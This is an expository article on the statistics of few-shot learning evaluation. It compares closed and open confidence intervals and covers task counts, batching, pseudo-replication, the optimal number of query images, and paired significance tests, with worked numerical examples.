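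On MSCOCO and Quickdraw the open interval is narrower because its sampler could build more than 600 tasks. If scores were equally spread under both samplers, the Quickdraw half-widths imply that the open interval used about 2,000 tasks. There were enough images for 77,000, so the run presumably had a cap. With the usual sampler, 600 tasks use under 1% of Quickdraw's images and repeat hardly any, so the closed interval is already nearly an open one. Lafargue and colleagues accept it as a fair approximation on datasets of this size.

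### Why the means move

The two samplers also give different accuracies. On Traffic Signs, CLIP with logistic regression falls from 82.99 to 77.02, a drop more than six times the half-width of either interval, and DINO with fine-tuning falls from 84.20 to 74.93. Both samplers draw on the same 39,252 images and both runs contain hundreds of tasks, so chance can't plausibly explain these drops. The two procedures are probably estimating different quantities.

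A likely cause, which Lafargue and colleagues do not test, is that some classes have many more images than others. The usual sampler gives every class the same share of tasks, but the sampler without replacement drops a class once it has too few images left. The later tasks therefore come only from the largest classes, which count for more in the mean. If the most common traffic signs resemble each other, as speed limit signs do, the later tasks are harder and the mean falls. On another dataset, the largest classes might be the easy ones, and the mean would rise.

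The other datasets fit this explanation fairly well:

- **Flowers.** According to Luo and colleagues, classes in the full dataset have between 40 and 258 images. A class of 40 runs out after two tasks, while one of 258 can last for twelve. The printed means match 11 tasks, although 1,425 images would be enough for 14.
- **MSCOCO and Fungi.** Classes are unequal here too, and the means shift by four points or more in most cases, down on MSCOCO and up on Fungi.
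- **Omniglot.** Every character has 20 drawings, so no class can outlast another, and the means move by less than a point.
- **Quickdraw.** The run stopped long before any class could run out, and the means move by less than half a point.

Textures and aircraft have classes of equal size, but their means still move by several points. These shifts are about as large as the half-widths of the open intervals, as expected with so few tasks. A difference in the code is a competing explanation to class size. Lafargue and colleagues note in their repository that the figures with replacement came from the original branch of the software and those without replacement from a modified one. Counting how often each class appears under each sampler would show whether class sizes are responsible.

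If they are, the two intervals on Traffic Signs have different centres because they describe different mixtures of classes. One ranking reverses between the samplers on this dataset, and the reversal may then reflect the change in mixture and have little to do with chance in the data.

### New images or new classes?

Lafargue and colleagues argue that open intervals cover the randomness of the data because, without reuse, classes and images are independent draws from an underlying distribution. This holds for images but usually not for classes, because their sampler removes used images from the pool but keeps a class available until few of its images remain. The seven tasks on the texture dataset DTD all use the same seven classes, so the open interval applies to new photographs of those textures but provides little evidence about other textures. On Omniglot, no class can appear twice, because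 a 5-way 5-shot task uses all 20 drawings of each character.

The random choice of test classes can have a large effect on a comparison. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) used *mini*-ImageNet's 64 training classes to train two few-shot methods, Prototypical Networks and one that fits a ridge-regression classifier to the support set. As the full population, they used 120 ImageNet classes that neither method had seen, on which one method was better by 0.5 points. They then repeatedly drew 20 of the 120 classes, the number in the standard *mini*-ImageNet test, and compared the methods on each draw.

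In 15 of 100 such draws, the worse method came out ahead, sometimes by more than half a point. In another 25, the better method's lead was more than twice its true size. Each comparison used 20,000 tasks per method, so task sampling added very little randomness. Elsewhere in the paper, the closed intervals for these methods have half-widths of about 0.15 points.

Reversals were more common when the population had more classes and less common when the test had more classes. With 552 classes in the population, 20% of draws reversed the order when the true gap was half a point, and 10% did when it was one point. In a similar experiment on *tiered*ImageNet, another subset of ImageNet, increasing the test from 20 classes to 160 cut reversals from 20% to zero. For ordinary image classification, with 100 test images for each known class and a half-point gap, only 3% of draws reversed the order.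 Few-shot benchmarks are less reliable in this respect because their test classes are a small sample.

Independence is an assumption even for images. Luo and colleagues include still frames from action videos in FewTrans. They take frames from separate clips to reduce the dependence between images, but accept that frames from the same video remain somewhat correlated. Such near-duplicates would make an open interval too narrow, even if each file were used only once.

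### Which interval answers the question

The closed interval is the right one for checking a reproduction. If a second team runs the same network on the same test split with a new random seed, the closed intervals should account for the difference between its mean and the published one. Researchers can also use the closed interval to check whether they ran enough tasks to estimate the result on that split precisely. A developer choosing a method for future photographs needs the open interval or an estimate of the dataset term, as does anyone claiming that one method is better in general.

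Most published few-shot tables report closed intervals, which cover only the randomness of drawing tasks from a fixed dataset. FewTrans, for example, draws its tasks this way, and its tests on new classes use only ten classes of textures and four of satellite photographs.

Recent benchmarks outside few-shot learning make a similar distinction. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests AI agents that write software on 100 programming tasks, with five runs of each. Its main interval comes from the spread across tasks and estimates how the score would change with a different, equally reasonable set of tasks. A separate interval, from the spread across the five runs, covers only variation in the agent's behaviour on the same tasks. The names can mislead readers who move between fields. The "task-sampling interval" in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* is close to an open interval because every task is a separate problem,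 while an interval from drawing few-shot tasks is closed because the tasks reuse the same images.

In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, three runs of one model with different random seeds had standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The paper warns against using this figure to compare models, because more of the uncertainty comes from which test items the benchmark contains. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) drew 1,000 test sets from larger pools and found that the random draw alone could noticeably change a model's result. Each set had 100 items, so a three-point difference was about three answers.

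### What both intervals omit

Both closed and open intervals treat the trained network as fixed. *VLA-Retain* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, says that its intervals are conditional on the trained models evaluated and do not estimate variation between training runs. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) studies how much benchmark scores vary between training runs, and argues that a single run is unreliable for some training-set sizes. Repeating the training to measure this variation is rarely practical for a network such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. A result showing that CLIP beats DINO on some dataset therefore applies to two particular sets of trained weights, and doesn't establish that one training method is better than the other.

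Neither interval covers the choice of dataset, either. Luo and colleagues picked their ten datasets from more than 40 candidates. They wanted class names in ordinary language and few mislabelled images, and they dropped datasets that were too easy for current networks or that overlapped with others. Another team with equally sensible criteria could have picked a different ten.

The ranking can depend on which datasets are included. In one comparison of pretrained networks, DINOv2-small averages 82.8% over ten datasets and CLIP averages 82.7%. CLIP scores 78.8% on aircraft to DINOv2-small's 67.3%, but only 54.8% on fungi to DINOv2-small's 69.9%. CLIP would lead by 1.5 points if the fungi dataset were left out, and DINOv2-small would lead by 1.4 if the aircraft dataset were left out instead.

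## How do the number of tasks, their size and batching change the verdict?

Researchers can draw any number of tasks from a fixed set of test images, and they choose how many query images each task contains and whether to average tasks in groups before measuring their spread. These choices change the half-width of the confidence interval, so they can turn a tie into a win without any change to either method. If one method is half a point better than another on a given test set, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, a test at the 0.05 level detects the difference in about 14% of experiments with 600 tasks per method and about 94% of experiments with 10,000.

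### The number of tasks

The table assumes that accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks and that the two methods run on independent sets of tasks. The 10-point figure is realistic, since *Instance-based Max-margin for Practical Few-shot Recognition* (2023) gives 64.93 ± 0.18 over 10,000 tasks as a typical few-shot result, which implies a standard deviation of 9.18 points. All gaps are in accuracy points.

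| Tasks per method | Half-width of each mean | Smallest significant gap | Gap detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a half-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 5% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6% |
| 600 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.62 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 94% |

A test detects a gap between two methods 80% of the time when the gap is about twice the half-width of each method's confidence interval. If a published table reports half-widths of 0.8 points, the experiment was probably too small to settle a gap much below 1.6 points. Halving the half-width takes four times as many tasks, and detecting a half-point gap 80% of the time takes about 6,300 tasks per method.

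Significant results from small experiments also overstate the gap between methods. With 10 tasks, a measured gap has to reach 9.4 points to be significant, so if the true gap is one point, any significant result is more than nine times the true gap.

Some papers run enough tasks to detect small gaps between methods. *Laplacian Regularized Few-Shot Learning* (2020) uses 10,000 tasks of 75 query images each, which it describes as the standard setting. Running that many tasks takes little compute for a method that only compares image features, but a lot for fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues report that a single evaluation of 600 tasks took between several hours and several days on one graphics card.

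In their EuroSAT experiment, a single 1-shot task could score anywhere from below 50% to above 80%, which implies a standard deviation of about 8 points or more. Suppose one network is truly 3 points better than another and both have a standard deviation of 8. If each runs on one task of its own, the worse network comes out ahead 40% of the time. With three tasks each, the usual number in the earlier studies that Luo and colleagues criticise, it still comes out ahead 32% of the time. With 600 tasks each, this practically never happens.

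*Instance-based Max-margin* concludes from its 9.18-point spread that after 10,000 tasks "the evaluation results are still unreliable". This confuses the spread of scores across tasks with the precision of their mean, whose standard error is only 0.09 points. The paper proposes an evaluation that needs only about three episodes. With three scores, the multiplier from Student's *t*-distribution is 4.30, so their mean would have a 95% interval as narrow as ±0.18 points only if the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.07 points.

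*Exploiting Target Knowledge from MLLMs for Robust Few-Shot Segmentation* (2026) tests the effect of task count. In segmentation, the method outlines an object, and the score measures how well the predicted and true outlines overlap. On a benchmark made from the COCO photographs, the method scored 74.3 with 1,000 tasks and averaged 73.5 over runs of 1,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tasks. The paper calls this gap marginal. But the average includes the 74.3, so the three longer runs must have averaged about 73.2. That is 1.1 points below the 1,000-task score, a difference at least as large as many published improvements.

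The precision of an average accuracy depends on the size of the tasks as well as their number. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* uses 1,000 tasks with one query image each, so every task scores either 0 or 100. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation is 40 points and the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is 2.5 points. At 50% accuracy, the half-width is 3.1 points. The paper justifies using 1,000 tasks by showing that the running average levels off well before the end. This is weak evidence that the average is close to the true value, because every running average levels off as tasks are added. The thousandth task can move it by at most 0.1 points.

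The same calculation applies in robotics, where each attempt at a task succeeds or fails. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot-control models, uses ten attempts per task and warns that the confidence interval for a success rate near 50% then has a half-width of about 30 points. To resolve differences of less than 10 points, it recommends at least 100 attempts per task, which reduces the half-width to about 10 points. But 100 attempts are too few to resolve such differences on a single task. Near 50%, two models with 100 attempts each must differ by 14 points for the gap to be significant, and detecting a 10-point gap 80% of the time takes about 390 attempts per model.

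### Batches of tasks

Some evaluations average tasks in batches and compute the spread from the batch means. This doesn't change the precision of the overall mean, because the same task scores go into it. For example, suppose 10,000 task scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the mean computed from individual scores is $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$ points. With five batches of 2,000, each batch mean has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{2{,}000} = 0.224$ points, so the standard error of the overall mean is $0.224/\sqrt{5}$, also 0.1 points.

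Grouping the tasks into five batches does make that precision harder to estimate. Five numbers give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the multiplier from Student's *t*-distribution rises to 2.78, the value for four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of batches).

| Grouping of 10,000 tasks | Standard deviation of the scores | Multiplier | Typical half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
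| 10,000 single tasks | 10 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| 100 batches of 100 | 1.0 | 1.98 | 0.20 |
| 20 batches of 500 | 0.45 | 2.09 | 0.21 |
| 5 batches of 2,000 | 0.22 | 2.78 | 0.28 |
| 2 batches of 5,000 | 0.14 | 12.7 | 1.27 |

With five batches, the half-width of the confidence interval also varies widely. In 95% of experiments it is between 0.10 and 0.46, while the half-width from 10,000 single scores stays within 2% of 0.196.

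Wider intervals can change the verdict. Suppose two methods are 0.45 points apart. If their intervals have half-widths of 0.20, they don't overlap, and one method is judged better under the overlap rule. If the half-widths are 0.28, the intervals overlap, and the same scores are judged a tie. The difference is significant in both cases when tested directly, but the p-value rises from 0.0015 to about 0.013.

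Batching makes sense if the tasks within a batch share something that varies between batches, for example if each batch tests a network from a separate training run. The batch means then vary with both the training run and the sampled tasks, and five runs provide only five pieces of evidence about training. If the batches are arbitrary groups of independent tasks, batching discards information.

A worse error is to report the standard deviation of the batch means as that of the tasks. For example, a paper might report 0.22 points, the standard deviation of its batch means, as the standard deviation over 10,000 tasks. A reader who divides 0.22 by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ and multiplies by 1.96 gets a half-width of 0.004 points, about 45 times too small. A researcher who uses 0.22 to plan a new experiment will calculate that five tasks are enough for a half-width of 0.2 points, when five tasks give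 a half-width of about 12 points.

*Meta-Learning Guided Pruning for Few-Shot Plant Pathology on Edge Devices* (2026) reports and correctly labels two kinds of spread, 2.3 points across tasks and 0.04 points across folds, which are different splits of the data. A mean over 1,000 independent tasks would have a 95% confidence interval of ±0.14 points, which matches neither number. The paper presents the small spread across folds as a sign of consistency, but much of that consistency comes from averaging. Even if the split made no difference, means of 1,000 such tasks would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 points.

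In *Learning to Focus*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported confidence intervals that were too wide. They ran a 600-task test ten times and averaged both the ten accuracies and the ten confidence intervals. On 1-shot *mini*-ImageNet their method scored 52.98 ± 0.84. The averaged half-width is that of a single run, but the mean comes from 6,000 tasks, so its half-width on that test set should be about $0.84/\sqrt{10} = 0.27$. The error changes no verdicts here. The best rival in their table scored 50.44 ± 0.82, which is clearly lower, and at 5 shots their lead over Prototypical Networks is 0.13 points, a tie with either half-width.

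### Pseudo-replication

Chen and colleagues write that they record the confidence interval for the 45,000 classification results in each 600-task test, which has 75 query images per task. If those results were independent, the interval's half-width at 53% accuracy would be 0.46 percentage points. Their table reports 0.84, which fits 600 task scores with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so they probably computed the interval from task scores.

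The gap between 0.46 and 0.84 exists because all 75 query images in a task depend on the same support set. If the one labelled example of a class is an odd photograph, the method misclassifies most queries from that class. The 45,000 answers therefore carry only about as much information as 13,600 independent ones. Statisticians call counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units pseudo-replication.

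In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested four language models that accept images on classifying pictures from a few examples, with five kinds of explanation. They used only one query image per support set, because further queries on the same set would make the results look more certain than they are. Averaging the answers within each task and treating the average as one score also avoids this problem, and the extra queries make that score more precise.

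Their design has the same problem at another level. They generated 26 support sets for each of four datasets and reused them for every model and every kind of explanation, so the 2,080 runs contain only 104 different questions. Reuse helps when comparing kinds of explanation. But an accuracy averaged over the four models combines four answers to each question, so its precision depends on the 104 questions rather than the 416 answers.

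Recent benchmarks for AI agents often make this mistake with repeated runs. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) tests language models on 145 tasks that fetch data from Korean public services. It runs all the tasks with eight random seeds and computes each interval from the eight averages. One interval is 27.6% to 31.0%. The fine-tuned models' intervals do not overlap those of their base models, and the paper concludes that the improvement is not an artifact of the benchmark's small size.

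The interval from eight reruns measures only the randomness in the model's own behaviour. If a model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, all eight averages would be identical and the interval would have no width, even on a benchmark of three tasks. An interval that also covers the choice of tasks has to be calculated from the spread across the 145 tasks. For a success rate near 29%, its half-width could be as large as 7.4 points, compared with the 1.7 points reported. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it has to come from the differences on individual tasks.

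*EpiBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on analyzing gene regulation data, correctly averages its three attempts at each problem before computing the interval across problems. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates its intervals by randomly resampling the data 10,000 times. It resamples whole tasks instead of single attempts, because attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. In one check, the researchers ran an unchanged system twice on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart. The success rate was the same both times, but the interval for the difference ran from −6.98 to +7.27 points, so they treat differences of a few points on that benchmark as noise.

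### How many query images per task?

Each extra query image in a task adds less new information than the last. If tasks may reuse images, adding queries still always helps slightly and has almost no downside. The open interval requires that no image appear in two tasks, so each extra query image leaves fewer images for other tasks. Lafargue and colleagues work out the best balance between the number of queries per task and the number of tasks.

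Let the test set have $C$ classes with $N$ images each. A task with $K$ classes, $S$ support images per class and $Q$ query images per class uses $K(Q+S)$ images, so the number of tasks is about

$$T \approx \frac{CN}{K(Q+S)}$$

Next comes the variance of a single task's score. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the classifier built from a task's support set correctly labels a query image of a given class. Write $m_1$ for the average of $\mu$ over classes and tasks, and $m_2$ for the average of $\mu^2$. Then $m_1 - m_2$ is the average of $\mu(1-\mu)$, the variance of one right-or-wrong answer once the support set is fixed. The score averages $KQ$ such answers, so

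$$\operatorname{Var}(A_t) = \alpha + \frac{m_1-m_2}{KQ}$$

The term $\alpha$ is the variance in true accuracy between tasks, where a task's true accuracy is the score it would give with unlimited query images. It reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty, so adding queries doesn't reduce it. The paper writes $\alpha$ as $m_2/K + m_3 - m_1^2$, where $m_3$ collects the products of $\mu$ for pairs of different classes. Because $\alpha$ is a variance, it can't be negative, although the paper considers what would follow if it were.

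Dividing by the number of tasks gives the variance of the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{A}) = \frac{K}{CN}\left(\alpha Q + \frac{\beta}{Q} + \gamma\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{S(m_1-m_2)}{K}$$

Here $\gamma$ does not depend on $Q$. The term $\alpha Q$ grows with $Q$ because larger tasks leave room for fewer of them. The term $\beta/Q$ shrinks because each score becomes less noisy. The sum is smallest where its slope, $\alpha - \beta/Q^2$, is zero:

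$$Q^* = \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{\alpha}} = \sqrt{\frac{S(m_1-m_2)}{K\alpha}}$$

If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, $\alpha$ is large and many small tasks work best. If tasks are much alike, a few large ones are better. The size of the dataset cancels out, so a larger test set narrows the interval without moving the best $Q$. (The paper's text says that $Q^*$ is constant in $S$ at this point, which must be a misprint for $N$.)

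Suppose 5-way 5-shot tasks have an average accuracy of 80%, and true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points between tasks, so $\alpha = 0.0025$. If $m_1 - m_2 = 0.15$, then $\beta = 5 \times 0.15/5 = 0.15$ and $Q^* = \sqrt{0.15/0.0025} = 7.7$. With 3,000 test images, the results are as follows.

| Queries per class | Disjoint tasks | Standard deviation across tasks | Standard error of the mean | Half-width |
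|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 18.0 | 1.80 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 60 | 9.2 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| 8 | 46 | 7.9 | 1.17 | 2.35 |
| 15 | 30 | 6.7 | 1.22 | 2.50 |
| 40 | 13 | 5.7 | 1.58 | 3.45 |

The width of the interval changes little near the best number of queries. Moving from the usual 15 queries to the best number narrows the interval by only 6%, but using 1 or 40 would widen it by about half.

Lafargue and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data, with two classes of numbers drawn from overlapping bell curves, and it fitted closely. With one shot, the best number of queries was 1. With 20 shots or more, a single large task gave the most precise mean. With that many examples, every support set produces nearly the same classifier, and every task contains the same two classes, so $\alpha$ almost vanishes. Real benchmarks draw different classes for each task, which keeps $\alpha$ above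 zero. A single task also provides no spread from which to compute an interval. Lafargue and colleagues could measure the variance only because they generated the artificial dataset many times.

On real images they could not compute $Q^*$ directly, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate, so they measured interval widths for many values of $Q$. With CLIP, the best values were about 1 query per class at 1 shot, 5 at 5 shots and 7 at 10 shots, all below the usual 15. DINOv2 gave similar values.

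Published intervals support these optima. The half-width gives the spread across tasks, and $m_1 - m_2$ can't exceed $m_1(1-m_1)$. Together, these put an upper limit on $Q^*$. The limit is 2.5 at 1 shot and 6.7 at 5 shots for the *mini*-ImageNet results of Chen and colleagues, and 8.9 for the texture example.

Choosing $Q$ well mattered less for verdicts than in theory. Paired tests reached a conclusion in 94 of 135 comparisons between methods with 15 queries per class, and in 97 with the better values of $Q$. This is partly because the curve is flat near its minimum. Lafargue and colleagues also assume that the best $Q$ for one method's accuracy is the best for the difference between two methods. That may be wrong, because $Q^*$ depends on the ratio between the variation across tasks and the noise in the answers, and pairing cancels some of each.

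The gain is larger on very small datasets because more tasks also give a better estimate of the spread, an effect the formula leaves out. The 840 texture images were enough for seven tasks with 15 queries per class, and would be enough for 16 tasks with 5. Given the spread in the texture example, the expected half-width falls from about 6.0 points to 4.9. The standard error hardly changes, from 2.5 to 2.3, but the multiplier drops from 2.45 to 2.13 because the spread is estimated from 16 scores instead of seven.

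### Choosing a sample size on a budget

Computing time can be scarcer than images. Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021), in *FLEX*, faced this when they built a few-shot benchmark for language, with tasks such as sorting news headlines by topic. Training their model on one task took more than a minute and a half of GPU time, while each extra test example took a fraction of a second. Earlier papers had made opposite choices, some with 5 tasks and large test sets and others with 1,000 tasks and small ones. They compared the options by simulation:

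1. Fix a total budget, from 24 to 84 GPU-hours, and a number of tasks, from 5 to 150. The measured costs determine how many test examples each task can have.
2. Pick an overall accuracy for an imaginary model, and draw each task's true accuracy from a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 5 points.
3. For every test example, draw a right or wrong answer at that task's accuracy.
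4. Compute the task scores, their mean and a 95% interval. Note the interval's width and whether it contains the overall accuracy.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times, and do the same for overall accuracies between 30% and 95%.

With more than 60 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy between 94% and 96% of the time at every budget. For each budget, one split between the number of tasks and the number of test examples per task gave the narrowest interval. Raising the budget from 36 to 48 GPU-hours narrowed that interval by 13%, and the next two 12-hour increases narrowed it by 9% and 7%. Bragg and colleagues chose 48 GPU-hours, which allowed 90 tasks with about 470 test examples each.

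The compute needed to train on a task has the same role as the support images in Lafargue and colleagues' formula. Each new task requires a fixed amount, and the larger that amount is, the more test examples each task should have.

The simulation's threshold of 60 tasks probably depends on the type of interval. Bragg and colleagues used a bootstrap, which redraws the observed scores at random and tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few scores. An interval from Student's *t*-distribution would have had nearly the right coverage even with five tasks, though it would have been very wide. The simulation also assumed too small a spread for UniFew, the baseline model in their study. UniFew's few-shot scores had standard deviations of 3.2 to 10.5 points across tasks, depending on the dataset, with an average of 7.9. A version with additional training averaged 5.6, close to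 the assumption. With 90 tasks and an accuracy of 70%, the interval's half-width would be about 1.1 points in the simulation, but a spread of 7.9 gives 1.6. By the rule of thumb above, 90 tasks can then reliably detect only gaps of at least about 3.3 points between methods that run on separate tasks.

One of their tables also shows how confusing a standard deviation with a half-width can change the verdict. The caption describes the intervals as 95% intervals, but the rows for UniFew contain standard deviations. On a dataset about relations between people, places and things, the table lists UniFew at 79.2 ± 7.5 and the version with additional training at 87.2 ± 1.2. These ranges overlap, so the overlap rule gives a tie. Another table reports the correct half-width for UniFew, 1.55, which puts the intervals more than five points apart.

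### Methods that use the query images jointly

All the arithmetic on task size assumes that the number of query images affects only the precision of a score. That is true for an inductive method, which labels each query image separately. A transductive method uses all the query images of a task together, without their labels, to decide how to label each of them. The unlabelled images give it more information about how the classes differ, so its accuracy depends on how many there are. (Papers on these methods often call the query set a batch, which has nothing to do with batches of tasks.)

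*Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) notes that transductive methods may lead inductive ones by as much as 10 points on standard benchmarks. *Learning to Propagate Labels* (2018) tested how one such method, trained with 15 queries per class, responds to different numbers of queries at test time. On *mini*-ImageNet, raising the number from 5 to 30 per class increased accuracy from 52.29% to 54.47% at 1 shot and from 66.97% to 70.36% at 5 shots. Most of the individual steps are small enough to be noise, but the overall rise is too large for that. *Leveraging the Feature Distribution in Transfer-based Few-Shot Learning* (2020) similarly found that another method's accuracy was near the inductive level for very small query sets, then rose quickly to a plateau.

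The query count can therefore reverse a ranking. In the 1-shot test, a hypothetical inductive method with a true accuracy of 53.4% would be about one point ahead of the transductive method with 5 queries per class and about one point behind with 30. Running 10,000 tasks would make both differences significant, because more tasks only make the estimate at each query count more precise. The formula for $Q^*$ does not account for this reversal, since it treats $m_1$ and $m_2$ as constants. Testing with one query per class, which gives the narrowest interval at 1 shot, would remove most of the queries that a transductive method relies on.

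The mix of classes in the query set matters too. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (2022) points out that standard tasks contain the same number of query images from every class, and that several transductive methods build this balance into their calculations. A user with unlabelled photographs wouldn't know the balance in advance. *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* drops another assumption, that every class in the support set also appears in the query set, and tests methods on tasks where only a few of many candidate classes do. A comparison that includes transductive methods needs a query set of the size and mix that users would actually have, even if another choice would give a narrower interval.

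## What is gained by running both methods on the same tasks?

Running both methods on the same tasks can make a comparison more precise without adding tasks or images. Researchers subtract one method's score from the other's on each task, then use a paired test to check whether the mean difference is zero. The mean difference equals the difference between the two methods' means, so pairing doesn't change the size of the gap. It makes the gap less uncertain, because anything that makes a task easy or hard for both methods cancels in the subtraction.

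### Hard tasks are hard for most methods

Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty*, trained small networks with four few-shot methods and tested them all on 10,000 1-shot tasks from *mini*-ImageNet. They measured a task's difficulty by the network's loss, which is high when the network gives the correct labels a low probability. For every pair of methods, the rank correlation between their task difficulties was above 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. When they kept the method but replaced the four-layer network with a 12-layer one, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.72.

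*On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (2021) found the same pattern with other methods. Task difficulty carried over most between two methods that fit similar classifiers on the same type of network, and least between methods that differed in both network and classifier. One cause is the mix of classes, since a task with both Malamutes and Dalmatians is harder for any method than one with five unrelated objects.

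Those correlations are for loss, but comparing accuracies requires the correlation between accuracies. In 2024, Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675 between two combinations of network and classifier on Traffic Signs. Their results on Quickdraw suggest a similar figure for fine-tuning and a linear classifier, both using CLIP. The half-widths are 0.38 and 0.36 points for the separate accuracies and 0.30 for the paired difference, which implies a correlation of at least 0.67 if both runs used 2,000 tasks, as the printed figures suggest. The true value is probably higher, because the paired run had a third as many query images per task, which makes each score noisier.

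### What the correlation is worth

Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across tasks, and $\rho$ the correlation between the scores. The variance of the mean difference over $T$ independent tasks is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\Delta}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{T}$$

If both methods have the same standard deviation, and so the same standard error $s$, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level when it exceeds 1.96 times this. Since the half-width of each method's interval is $h = 1.96s$, the smallest significant gap is

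$$h\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

When $\rho = 0$, the threshold is $1.41h$, the same as for independent tasks. It falls as the correlation rises, as the table shows. The third column uses the half-width of 0.52 from the texture example.

| Correlation between scores | Smallest significant gap, in half-widths | The same gap in points | Separate tasks per method that match 600 shared ones |
|---|---|---|---|
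| 0 | 1.41 | 0.74 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1,200 |
| 0.675 | 0.81 | 0.42 | about 1,850 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 6,000 |

When the two methods' accuracies across shared tasks have a correlation of 0.675, a gap of 0.9 confidence-interval half-widths is significant, even though each mean lies inside the other method's interval. Requiring the intervals not to overlap would raise the threshold to two half-widths, about 2.5 times the correct one. Pairing also reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a half-point gap from 6,300 separate tasks per method to about 2,000 shared ones.

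In FewTrans, Luo and colleagues fixed the random seed so that every method gets the same sequence of tasks, and they ran paired tests over all 6,000 tasks. Yet when they compare ways of adapting CLIP's image network, they cite overlapping confidence intervals as a sign that most of the methods perform alike. On aircraft, ordinary fine-tuning scores 70.7 ± 1.3 and TSA, which adds small trainable modules to the network, scores 72.2 ± 1.2. If the two methods had been run on independent sets of tasks, this gap would have a p-value of 0.10. With a correlation of 0.675 between their scores on shared tasks, the p-value would be about 0.004.

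### Eight tasks, tested both ways

Suppose methods A and B run on the same eight tasks, each with 100 query images, so that one image is worth one point.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 58 | 66 | 70 | 72 | 76 | 79 | 85 | 86 | 74 |
| Method B | 72 | 75 | 67 | 84 | 95 | 80 | 91 | 84 | 81 |
| B minus A | 14 | 9 | −3 | 12 | 19 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 7 |

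Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 9.5 points. With eight scores per method, the t multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.36, so the intervals are 74 ± 8.0 and 81 ± 7.9, and each contains the other method's mean.

An unpaired test ignores which scores belong to the same task. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{9.5^2/8+9.5^2/8}$, or 4.7 points, so the 7-point gap is 1.5 standard errors and the p-value is 0.16.

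A paired test uses only the differences in the bottom row, which have a standard deviation of 7.9 points and a standard error of $7.9/\sqrt{8} = 2.8$. The gap is now 2.5 standard errors, the p-value is 0.041, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 13.6 points. The correlation between the two rows of scores is 0.65, close to the value on Traffic Signs.

### Which paired procedure?

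The calculation above is the paired t-test. Three other procedures use the same eight differences, and they don't all give the same verdict.

| Procedure | What it assumes, besides independent tasks | Result for the eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The mean difference is nearly normal | p = 0.041 |
| Permutation test | If the methods are equal, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive | p = 0.055 |
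| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | If the methods are equal, the differences are symmetric around zero | p = 0.078 |
| Paired bootstrap | The observed tasks represent the tasks that could have been drawn | 95% interval from about 2 to 12 |

The permutation test relies on the fact that if the two methods are equal, the labels "A" and "B" are interchangeable within each task, so each difference could equally have had the opposite sign. Eight differences have $2^8 = 256$ possible patterns of signs. The mean is at least 7 points above or below zero in 14 of them, so the p-value is 14/256, or about 0.055. The test doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, and it works with any number of tasks. With hundreds of tasks, researchers can't list every pattern, so they try a few thousand at random, and the result nearly always agrees with the t-test.

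The Wilcoxon test replaces each difference with its rank by size. The two negative differences, −2 and −3, have ranks 2 and 3, which sum to 5. Of the 256 sign patterns, 10 give a sum of 5 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 20/256, or 0.078. Using ranks limits the effect of a single extreme task, but it also means that the test doesn't compare averages. Suppose B beats A by one point on 480 of 600 tasks and loses by four points on the other 120. Their averages are identical, but the Wilcoxon test favors B with a p-value far below 0.001. Few-shot tables rank methods by mean accuracy, so they would show a tie.

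The paired bootstrap redraws tasks at random with replacement, keeping each task's two scores together, and records the mean difference each time. The middle 95% of these means forms the 95% confidence interval. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of differences, but its interval is too narrow when there are few tasks. For the eight tasks, the interval is about a fifth narrower than the t-test's, and with 600 tasks the two are practically the same.

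The t-test is therefore a reasonable default when there are hundreds of tasks and accuracies are not close to 100%, and the permutation test is safer for a few dozen tasks or fewer. Researchers should choose the test before seeing the results. Otherwise, with the eight tasks above, they could pick the test that gave the verdict they preferred.

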